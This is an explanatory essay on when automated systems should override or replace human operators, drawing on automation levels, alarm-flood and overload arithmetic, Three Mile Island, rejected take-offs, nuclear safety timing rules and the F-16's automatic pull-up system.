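# When automated systems should override or replace human operators

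## What it means to take a human out of control

Automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person used to carry out. Most automated systems still have a human operator, such as a driver, a pilot, an air traffic controller or a doctor using a diagnostic program. The operator normally has some degree of oversight, which is the power to monitor the system and to stop, correct or reverse what it does. Operators usually don't need to use that power, because the machine does roughly what they would have done. Who has the final say matters when the operator's commands conflict with the machine's. Suppose a car's sensors detect an obstacle and its software commands full braking while the driver is still pressing the accelerator. Only one command can prevail, and in practice an engineer has chosen which one in advance.

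An override happens when a human's decision replaces a machine's, or the reverse. For example, a driver can override a car by switching off the cruise control, and a car can override its driver by braking while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

### For a moment or for good

*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses car brakes to show how much the word "automation" covers. Anti-lock brakes pulse after the driver has pressed the pedal, so the driver still decides to brake and can steer better while doing so. Collision-avoidance braking acts on sensor data without any input from the driver, but it takes control only for the length of the emergency and returns it a few seconds later.

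A car that needs no driver has replaced the human permanently. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes the route to this point on a scale of driving automation, and notes that somewhere along it the human changes from pilot to co-pilot. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 3 the car drives, but the human must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the car handles all the driving but may still let the human override it, and at level 5 it needs no human intervention.

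People often argue from one of these cases to the other, and the step is not safe. A momentary override has to be right in a narrow set of situations that a designer can describe beforehand, and a person remains on hand for everything else. A permanent replacement has to cope with the whole job, including situations that nobody thought to list. The person whom a machine overrides for one second also stays in practice, while the person it replaces does not. Good results from emergency braking are therefore only weak evidence for the driverless car. (Momentary overrides have a problem of their own: something has to trigger them, and a false trigger stops a car on an empty road.)

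Chignell and colleagues would let an autonomous machine permanently replace human operators only after it achieves "mastery", meaning that nobody disputes its superiority to human experts. Chess programs have reached mastery. It is much harder to demonstrate in diagnosis, because patients vary widely and people disagree about how much worse one kind of error is than another. As a machine's ability approaches an expert's, the task enters what they call a zone of uncertainty, where it becomes hard to tell which work should go to the machine and which to the human.

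### Lists, levels and stages

Engineers have long tried to divide work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about how to design a better air traffic control system, listed what people do better, such as exercising judgement and improvising, and what machines do better, such as working fast and repeating routine tasks. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who did much of the later work on the subject, calls the list "well out of date" in *Automation as alien* (2014), because sensors and computers now clearly outperform people in many of the areas where Fitts considered people better.

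Comparing humans with machines is also open to objection as a method, whatever is on the list. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that people have always made the comparison on technological premises, which is why humans have rarely compared well. The FAA has never quite settled whether design should start from such a comparison. *Automation*, its 2003 chapter of design rules, includes Fitts's principle in nearly pure form, that designers should automate only the functions machines perform well. But another rule in the chapter says designers should start from the goals of the whole system, not from a comparison of automated with manual work.

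Fitts's list has a more basic limit as a guide to who should have the final say. It divides tasks between people and machines, but doesn't cover what should happen when a person and a machine work on the same task and reach different answers.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, came closer to that question. They were reviewing the remote control of undersea vehicles, where an operator on the surface works a manipulator far below, and they set out ten levels of automation between full human control and full machine control. At level 1 the human does the entire task. At levels 2 and 3 the computer offers options. The higher levels correspond roughly to three phrases now in common use. A human is in the loop if the machine needs approval for each action, on the loop if the human watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if the human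 has no part in the individual decision. Four of the levels, in the wording that The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020) gives them, slightly shortened, look like this:

| Level | What happens | The human's place |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and performs it unless the human stops it within a given time | On the loop |
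| 7 | The computer selects an action, performs it and informs the human afterwards | Out of the loop |
| 10 | The computer selects an action, performs it and decides whether the human learns anything about it | Out of the loop |

If a distracted operator does nothing, the machine waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. How useful the veto is at level 6 depends almost entirely on how long the operator has to use it. Ten minutes may be plenty, but two seconds may be too short for the operator to intervene.

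Sheridan argues that the old dispute about keeping operators "in the loop" is about choosing among levels of automation rather than between two options. In 2014 he placed the decision tools then appearing on air traffic controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5, and noted that controllers did not yet have anything like the automation found in cockpits.

A single number can't fully describe how automated a system is, because the system does several things in the course of one decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages, each with its own level from manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A conflict detector for air traffic control, for example, automates almost all of the gathering and analysis. It collects the positions of aircraft, projects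 their paths and raises an alert when two of them will pass too close together. The controller decides which aircraft to turn and gives the instruction by radio. The controller formally has the final say, but Sheridan asks whether someone who waits for such alerts will have time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide and contact the aircraft. Automating the early stages can reduce the time a person has for the later ones, even when those stay manual.

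Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design primarily by how it affects the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. That order is sensible for designing a workstation around an operator who will stay, but it is less obviously right for deciding whether to keep the operator at all.

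Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects to these scales because a single line from human control to machine control makes every gain for one a loss for the other. He measures the two separately and wants designers to aim for a lot of both. Anti-lock brakes seem to support his view, since the driver steers better because a machine has taken over part of the braking. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that frameworks of levels help in designing highly automated systems at all, because their predictive value is questionable. They may well be right about prediction, but the levels remain useful as a vocabulary for authority, since using them requires a designer to state what happens when the human disagrees or is silent.

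### Wiener's warning

None of these schemes guarantees that a human who formally holds control can exercise it. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this problem well before the ten levels existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. Machines act far faster than humans over a limited range of tasks, so people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism is of no use. In his example, a car may hit the wall before the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

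Wiener also argued that being able to change the machine's course is not enough, because the operator may lack the information needed to decide when to do so. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because no signal comes back about the position of the limbs. If a machine takes in data faster than its operators can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The delay can be long. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

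Sheridan describes a crash that closely fits the ataxia comparison. On the approach to San Francisco in 2013, the pilot flying Asiana flight 214 disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, which the crew relied on to hold the aircraft's speed, into a mode that no longer did so. None of the three people watching noticed the change. The aircraft lost height and then speed. The crew tried to abort the landing at 100 feet but failed, and the landing gear and rear fuselage struck the seawall. The crew had full authority over the engines throughout but did not know they needed to use it.

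Wiener concluded that people's understanding of a machine should keep pace with its performance, not that they should refuse to build fast machines. He also concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt should be quite sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want, since nobody can check this while the process is running.

### The rule of final human authority

Traditionally, the human keeps the final say. The FAA's 2003 chapter made this a binding requirement, stating that automated systems "shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role". *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) kept that sentence in the edition approved for use across the agency. The standard covers air traffic and technical operations systems, not cockpits, but pilots work under much the same principle.

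The FAA gives two reasons for keeping the user in command: the user is ultimately responsible for the task, and automation can fail. Inagaki (2018), in *人間中心の自動化* ("Human-Centred Automation"), develops the first reason. Investigators of an air accident turn to the pilot first, so the pilot must have authority to match that responsibility. Inagaki adds that a pilot who is trying to prevent an accident should not have to ask anyone's permission, because asking takes time.

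Neither reason is conclusive. Who is responsible depends on who has authority at least as much as the reverse, and a society that let machines decide could try to hold manufacturers responsible for the results. This would risk a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because no person controlled or could foresee the machine's act. Machines sometimes break down, but people fail too. The possibility of a breakdown is a good reason to keep a human in reserve, but it does not show that the human is right when the two disagree.

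Under the FAA's 2003 chapter, automation should not be able to veto the user's actions "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". The FAA cites earlier work by Inagaki, among others, for this rule. Another rule says that automation should only suggest a preferred action when uncertainty and risk are greater. The two rules conflict in any emergency that is both dangerous and fast-moving, as most emergencies are.

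When Cardosi and colleagues redrafted the chapter in 2021, they left out both the command rule and the rule against machine vetoes. Their draft instead requires that operators have an override for controls critical to the integrity of the system. It also requires that when the system overrides a user's choice of an unsafe mode, it inform the user that it has rejected the command. The omission may just be editing, since they cut or moved a great deal else. Still, the draft bases override on where it is needed and no longer on who is in command.

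Sheridan had doubted the general rule for years. In *Human centered automation* (1995), he asked whether that popular phrase was an oxymoron or common sense, and questioned how well people suit the role of monitor and emergency backup. In a 2002 book, which The Aerospace Corporation summarises, he wrote that final human authority "is not always the safest way" and that in many systems the human is not to be trusted. He also noted that people can handle only control tasks slower than about one cycle per second. These are an experienced engineer's judgements, not measurements, and they don't specify which systems he meant. By 2014 he was more specific, writing that if a human must perform some function within a well-defined window of time, automation "had better take control", if only to buy time for the human to recover. But he was unsure whether designers can define such situations well,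 or how long the machine should wait before stepping in. He read most of the research as favouring some level between full automation and full human control.

### Four tests

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four different arguments for machine control as one. A case for machine control passes the load test if the operator receives more information than a person can process. It passes the time test if the harm would arrive before a person could understand the situation, decide and act. It passes the accuracy test if the machine alone makes better decisions than a human does, even a human who has the machine's advice. The automation threshold is the level of accuracy at which the machine alone starts to outperform a human with its advice. A case passes the evidence test if trials and operating records are extensive enough, and close enough to the real conditions of use, to justify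 relying on the machine without a human check.

The FAA's 2003 chapter contains parts of all four in different places. According to the chapter, automation that adapts to the situation should step in when the user is ignoring a critical amount of information, and it should be at least as skilled as the user. The exception for lack of time appears under a separate heading, as does the requirement to test systems both in normal operation and in failure.

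A case can pass one of these tests without passing the others. An operator may be overwhelmed by alarms, but the computer may be no better at finding the fault. A program may read X-rays more accurately than a doctor, but if the doctor has only one image to read and plenty of time, neither load nor time is a reason to remove the doctor. A new machine may be better than its operator before anyone has the data to show it. A machine that acts too fast for humans to intervene passes the time test, but it needs stronger evidence in advance because nobody can correct it while it runs.

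## When there is more information than an operator can process

An operator is overloaded when work arrives faster than the operator can finish it. Engineers measure this with utilisation, the share of an operator's time that the incoming work would take up:

utilisation = arrival rate × average handling time

If an alarm arrives every 90 seconds on average and takes 45 seconds to deal with, utilisation is 0.5 and the operator is busy half the time. If an alarm arrives every 30 seconds, utilisation is 1.5. The operator then receives 120 alarms an hour but can clear only 80, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. The backlog keeps growing as long as utilisation stays above 1, because the operator is already working without a pause.

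Delays become serious well before utilisation reaches 1, because alarms come in bunches. In a simple queueing model, where alarms arrive at random and handling times vary widely, the average time from an alarm's arrival to its resolution is the average handling time divided by (1 − utilisation). If handling takes 45 seconds on average, resolution takes an average of 90 seconds at a utilisation of 0.5, seven and a half minutes at 0.9 and 15 minutes at 0.95. An operator who has spare time on average can therefore still resolve an alarm too late. Very low utilisation isn't ideal either. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) assumes that operators work best within a band around some optimal utilisation, and proposes adding rest periods to keep utilisation from rising above that band.

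### Alarm floods

Process industries such as refining and chemicals have a benchmark for overload, the alarm flood. This is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) takes this benchmark from an American standard, ISA-18.2, and from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA).

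The target for normal running is about one alarm every ten minutes because, according to the guidance, an operator should need about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. If each alarm took up the full ten minutes, utilisation would be 1 at the target rate and 10 at the threshold of a flood. The true load is lower because the operator can use some of that time for other work while waiting. The benchmark is a rule of thumb for large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other plants to adjust it.

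Many plants have been nowhere near it. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with figures for several industries:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The power industry averages one alarm every 43 seconds, day and night. An operator who spent 45 seconds on each would never catch up, even when nothing was wrong at the plant. Operators presumably cope by ignoring most alarms, a habit the IChemE Safety Centre warns about.

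The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed a flood of this kind. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took 45 seconds to handle (an illustrative figure), utilisation would have been almost 19, so keeping up would have taken about 19 people. One person would have dealt with 14 or 15 alarms and left about 260 untouched.

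The conclusion hardly depends on the 45-second figure. To keep up alone, an operator would have had to deal with each alarm in 2.4 seconds, barely long enough to read it. The alarms were not 275 separate problems, since one fault can set off dozens of alarms, and an operator who finds the fault can dismiss the rest. But the fault is harder to find during a flood of alarms, and HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the control room's displays gave no proper overview of the process. The control system also showed one valve as open when it was shut.

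The Milford Haven rate equals 250 alarms in ten minutes, not far above the peak of 220 that the Energy Institute gives for oil and gas. By that comparison the alarm flood was fairly ordinary, and other problems at the refinery made it dangerous.

### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators facing a flood of alarms overrode a safety system that was working correctly. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The turbine shut down automatically. Less heat was leaving the reactor, so the pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Up to this point, the plant had responded as designed.

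The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel showed that the power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), in *The Need For Change*, found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator later told the investigators that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because it gave him no useful information.

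Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system. The operators watched the water level rise in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that such an instrument seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. NRC investigators found that the staff relied on the pressurizer level instead.

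About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Steam bubbles soon formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer. This kept the pressurizer's level high, which seemed to confirm that the system had plenty of water. The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a backup valve behind it. By then the top of the core was out of the water. The reactor partially melted down, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public.

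According to the President's Commission, the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the emergency cooling. Overriding the automatic system was therefore a mistake. An engineer at the reactor's supplier had seen operators turn off emergency cooling in an earlier incident, and 13 months before the accident he urged that operators receive clear instructions about it, but none followed. An NRC official described to the President's Commission a belief in the agency that "the operator was a force for good", so that ignoring the operator in a safety analysis could only make the analysis more cautious.

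Overload explains only part of what went wrong. The alarms were at their worst in the first minutes, but the operators failed to diagnose the leak for more than two hours. In that time, an alarm indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and a written procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The operators discounted the reading because the pipe usually ran hot. The President's Commission blamed poor training and confusing procedures as well as the control room. It also noted that the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which equipment must handle because people cannot react in time, and had neglected slow leaks like this one. An instrument that showed the valve's actual position might have helped more than any reduction in alarms.

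### How many machines one person can supervise

The same arithmetic limits how many robots or drones one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long it can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put it back on course. Each robot takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time. The operator's limit, called fan-out, is the number of robots that brings total utilisation to 1:

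fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drone fleets, provides some realistic numbers. In its pilot studies, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds on average. Taking manual control of one took about 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, fan-out would be 263 / 38, or about seven drones. (Manual control was only one of three kinds of interaction, and the study went on to test fleets of 5, 10 and 15.)

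The formula assumes that no drone ever has to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that waiting has to be part of the model, since it can cause the whole system to fail. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not yet noticed or understood the new problem. A simple way to correct the formula is to add the average waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

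fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With no waiting, this gives the same answer as before. In the drone example, the neglect time is 225 seconds (263 − 38). If each drone also waits 38 seconds for attention, fan-out drops from about seven to about four.

In their own simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on people who remotely help automated vehicles past road works, also found that the average wait per request grew as the number of requests increased. The delay also depended on how operators controlled the vehicle, and was shortest when they planned a path for it and longest when they guided its trajectory.

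Tests with people give limits of a similar size. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier work by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites a range of eight to twelve. These numbers depend heavily on the task, and an operator who can send one command to a whole group can manage far more. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older formulas are too optimistic, partly because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves. An operator with a fan-out of seven who supervises 15 drones formally has the final say over all of them, but can exercise it over only about half.

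### Reducing the load

An organisation with overloaded operators can hire more staff, give each operator fewer machines, or reduce the number of alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with the few alarms that repeat most often for no good reason, because fixing these brings a large gain for little work. Engineers can then prioritise the remaining alarms, aiming for about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. They can program the system to suppress some alarms under set conditions, and operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* says the goal is the right number of alarms for current conditions, which may mean different alarms during start-up and normal running.

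Filtering is less reliable in unforeseen accidents because someone has to decide in advance which signals are unimportant. At Three Mile Island, a filter might have hidden the drain pipe's high temperature, because it had been high for so long that the staff no longer thought it meant anything.

Adaptive automation transfers part of the operator's work to a machine when the load rises and returns it when the load falls. It is hard to decide who or what should trigger the switch. An overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help, but a machine that switches by itself can leave the operator unsure which tasks are still theirs.

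*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) reports two experiments, done for NASA, that tested this. In the first, 17 students ran a simulated plant. Their main task was to keep the water in two reservoirs between upper and lower limits. They also had to reset any of four gauges that rose too high, and to click on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauges. Montgomery compared five arrangements. In one, the students decided both when to hand over the gauges and when to take them back. In the other four, the computer took over the gauges when performance slipped, judged either by the reservoirs alone or by all three tasks. The student decided when to take the gauges back in two of these, and the computer decided in the other two.

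None of the arrangements improved performance on the main task, but some improved performance on the gauges. When the computer judged all three tasks and the student decided when to take back control, 95% of the gauge problems got a correct response, compared with 86% when the students did all the switching. Montgomery attributes gains like this mostly to the computer doing the gauge task for longer. Students were also more confused when the computer could switch the task. Montgomery measured this by counting how often they tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling. This happened on 1.4% of screen updates when the students controlled the switching, 6.1% when the computer could only take the task away, and 9.4% when it could also hand it back.

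The second experiment, with 18 students, added a compromise in which the computer signalled when to switch but the student pressed the key. The extra confusion from two-way switching disappeared. This suggests that people keep better track of changes they make themselves, although the comparison is between two small groups in separate experiments. Gauge performance was lower than when the computer took over by itself (90% against 95%), because the students used the automation less. Montgomery also tried having the computer act only if performance was still getting worse after crossing the limit. With this rule, students scored more points and spent less time in automation, while gauge performance fell by less than two percentage points.

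These results favour a machine that prompts the operator and doesn't react to every brief lapse. They come from students in sessions of under ten minutes, so they are weak evidence about operators on a night shift in a control room. A computer can do the gauge task almost perfectly, since it only has to notice a marker crossing a line. The experiments therefore tested who should trigger the switch in a case where the machine's ability to do the task was not in doubt.

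Handing over a whole task may also free less attention than designers expect. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, put 12 pilots in a simulator where they had to fly a course, watch the aircraft's systems and destroy targets on the ground. The pilots responded to system problems faster when the computer found the targets and they released the weapon than when the computer did both. Full automation gave them less to do by hand, but they still had to check the computer's work, because the experiment required them to report afterwards how many targets it had correctly destroyed. Pilots who were free to ignore the targeting might have done better on the other tasks.

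### What overload says about the machine

An overloaded operator is no longer an effective check on the machine. If each alarm took 45 seconds to examine, one operator at Milford Haven could have examined about 5% of the alarms at the rate they arrived, and a right to veto the machine's response to the other 95% would have had no effect. The same applies to someone who has to approve the actions of too many AI agents. Removing the human in these conditions loses little oversight, because hardly anything is being checked.

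The formula for utilisation doesn't include the machine's accuracy, so an overloaded operator isn't enough reason for the machine to take over. Suppose a computer had responded to all 275 alarms by itself. It would have made about three mistakes if it was right 99% of the time, and 110 if it was right 60% of the time.

The same faulty information that misleads an operator can also mislead a computer. The control system at Milford Haven showed a shut valve as open, and the panel at Three Mile Island suggested that an open valve was shut. A computer that relied on either signal would have started from the same mistake as the staff. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started when they were needed because they responded to a different measurement, the falling pressure, using a simple rule that engineers had worked out beforehand. That is a good argument for making those pumps harder to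 switch off, and it would apply even if no alarms had been sounding. The pumps couldn't stop the leak, however, which ended when a person closed the backup valve.

Sometimes a process can be shut down without the operator or the computer diagnosing the problem. One failing HSE identified at Milford Haven was that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Automatic shutdown during a severe alarm flood would need much less evidence to justify it than letting a computer run the refinery through the emergency, though false alarms would cause expensive shutdowns. It also works only where stopping is safe. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down within eight seconds, but its core still melted because it needed cooling for hours afterwards.

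## When there is no time to ask a human

Some hazards develop too quickly for a machine to wait for a human's permission to act. A driver who hears a collision warning may have only a few seconds before the impact. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, contrasts this with the collision warning in an airliner, which comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. Airline pilots also train to respond to these warnings, while most drivers have never practised responding to theirs. Whether there is time to ask a human therefore depends on the person as well as the hazard.

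### A rule for acting at once

Suppose an alarm goes off, and the machine can either act immediately or ask a human first. Which is better depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the alarm is right
- q, the chance that the human answers too late
- L, the loss if the hazard strikes
- K, the cost of acting needlessly

Assume for now that the machine's action always prevents the harm, and that a human who answers in time always decides correctly. If the machine acts at once, it does something wrong only when the alarm is false, so its average cost is (1 − p) × K. If it asks first, a false alarm costs nothing, because the human rejects it or the machine goes on waiting. The loss comes when the alarm is right and the human is late, which costs p × q × L on average. The machine should act at once when asking is the more expensive choice:

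p × q × L > (1 − p) × K

Suppose, for example, that the alarm is right half the time (p = 0.5), the hazard does 1,000 units of harm, and a needless action does 10. If the human is late one time in five (q = 0.2), asking leads to an average harm of 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 100, while acting at once leads to 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the machine should act. If the human is late only one time in a thousand, the average harm from asking falls to 0.5, so the machine should ask. The two choices are equal at q = 0.01. With these numbers, the machine should therefore act without asking if the human would be late more than one time in a hundred, even though half its alarms are false.

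Neither assumption is quite true. People who answer in time sometimes answer wrongly, which increases the expected loss from asking and favours letting the machine act. But the machine's action can fail too. If it fails in a fraction f of the real emergencies that a prompt human would have handled, the left side of the rule becomes p × (q − f) × L, so the machine's speed brings no benefit if it fails as often as the human is late.

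Good values for q are also hard to find. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9% of the drivers neither braked nor steered. That figure can't serve as q, because the sample leaves out every driver who reacted in time and avoided the crash. But it suggests that designers shouldn't assume a driver will respond at all.

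Many machines have a third option, which is to wait for the human until the last moment when the machine's own action would still work. This gives the human as much time as possible, and the machine acts only if the human does nothing. A task force of Japan's transport ministry chose this for automatic emergency braking in 2011. It wanted the brakes to come on as late as possible while still avoiding the collision, so that the system would not interfere with drivers who were already reacting. At that last moment, any further answer will come too late, so q is 1 and only the reliability of the alarm and the two costs still matter. The drawback is that a late action has to be forceful and leaves little margin for small sensor errors.

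### Inagaki's analysis of the rejected take-off

Inagaki has worked out who should decide whether to abort a take-off when an engine fails. The deadline for that decision is a speed, known as V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If the engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. From V1 onwards, the pilot should take off with the remaining power and make an emergency landing, because too little runway is left to stop safely.

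During takeoff, pilots have one or two seconds to notice an alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. In a worked example in Business & Commercial Aviation (2019), beginning to stop two seconds after reaching V1, the highest speed at which pilots can start to abort and still stop on the runway, adds 500 feet to the stopping distance, and the aircraft runs off the runway.

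In Inagaki's model, the engine alert may be false. The pilot may judge it correctly, misjudge it or hesitate, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki compared three options: an automated system that makes the decision, a pilot who trusts the alert when in doubt, and a pilot who distrusts it when in doubt. For each, he calculated the expected loss from three kinds of mistake. The aircraft might stop needlessly. It might take off when it should have stopped, and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. Or it might try to stop too late and run off the end of the runway.

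| When the alert comes | Who has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|
| Well below V1 | The pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who doesn't hesitate can still start to stop in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| So near V1 that only the machine can start to stop in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| Too late for either to start to stop by V1 | The machine |

The pilot probably does better at low speed because he or she has time to recognise a false alert. In the third case, only the machine is fast enough to stop the aircraft, but it might be stopping for a false alert. In the last case, the correct decision is always to continue, and a pilot who hesitates or tries to stop can only make things worse. In all four cases, a hesitating pilot does at least as well by distrusting the alert as by trusting it.

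Inagaki concluded that authority over the decision should pass from the pilot to the machine as the aircraft accelerates. He also found that changing the display could let the pilot keep authority throughout. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out under pressure which one applies. In his model, a pilot shown "Go" or "Abort" directly would do as well as the machine in the last case.

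Inagaki and colleagues then tested this in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. The new messages helped pilots decide correctly, but some still ran off the runway when they had full authority. None did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off once it was too late for a human to stop. This supports giving the computer authority, though only for a narrow decision. Pilots may need to reject a take-off for reasons other than engine failure, so a computer that considers only engine failure could continue when it shouldn't.

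### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators rely on automatic systems for a fixed period after a fault begins. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers faults that typically need a response in less than 30 minutes. Safety systems should start automatically after such a fault, and the plant should stay safe for about 30 minutes without human action. Operators may start safety systems themselves during that time, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct safety action, as operators did at Three Mile Island.

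The half hour gives staff time to think, because a power reactor is complex enough that they may not quickly see what has gone wrong. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also sets 30 minutes, but ONR points out that WENRA counts from the fault itself, while the UK counts from when the operators become aware of the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

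The rule lets designers rely on faster human action if they justify it. WENRA also expects clear written procedures for any such action and regular practice in a full simulator. The rule applies to the faults that a plant's designers planned for, not to more severe accidents. The operator of a simpler nuclear facility can argue that it needs less time.

American practice puts more weight on timing each action. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, existing plants in 1978 relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. After a leak, staff at some plants had to manually switch the emergency cooling system to recirculate its water. One plant later changed its procedure for this switch and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The NRC found in 1997 that the plant lacked adequate empirical evidence to support the shorter time. *Time Response Criteria for Manual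 Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), an American Nuclear Society standard, now sets out methods for calculating and validating such times.

Timing each action is more precise than allowing a fixed half hour, but a designer can easily overestimate how fast a tired crew will work. The fixed period is harder to justify shortening. It is a convention, however, and doesn't guarantee that the crew will have understood the fault by the end of it.

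It is also hard to let operators cancel only incorrect safety actions, because equipment that could reliably tell correct actions from incorrect ones would not have started the incorrect ones. A lock that stops operators from cancelling correct actions will therefore often stop them from cancelling incorrect ones too. This is acceptable for a system such as emergency cooling if running it needlessly mainly costs money, while failing to run it can melt the core. In the rule above, this means K is small compared with L.

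### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The leading cause of death among F-16 pilots has been flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's description of the fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system. Hard turns can make a pilot black out or lose all sense of direction, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them.

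As Inagaki describes it, the system gives a "pull-up" warning when it predicts a collision with the terrain. If the pilot pulls up hard, the system does nothing more. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system takes control, flies the recovery, and returns control once the terrain ahead is clear. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override it.

These features give high priority to not interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up early would spoil attacks and give pilots a reason to switch it off. Because the system waits, it rarely intervenes needlessly, and a conscious pilot can act first.

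This system works better if it can override the pilot than if it needs the pilot's approval. Popular Science describes two incidents over Nevada, about six months apart, in which an F-16 pilot lost consciousness and the software recovered the aircraft. In one, it took over at about 2,600 feet. An unconscious pilot can't give approval, so a system that required it would have let both aircraft crash.

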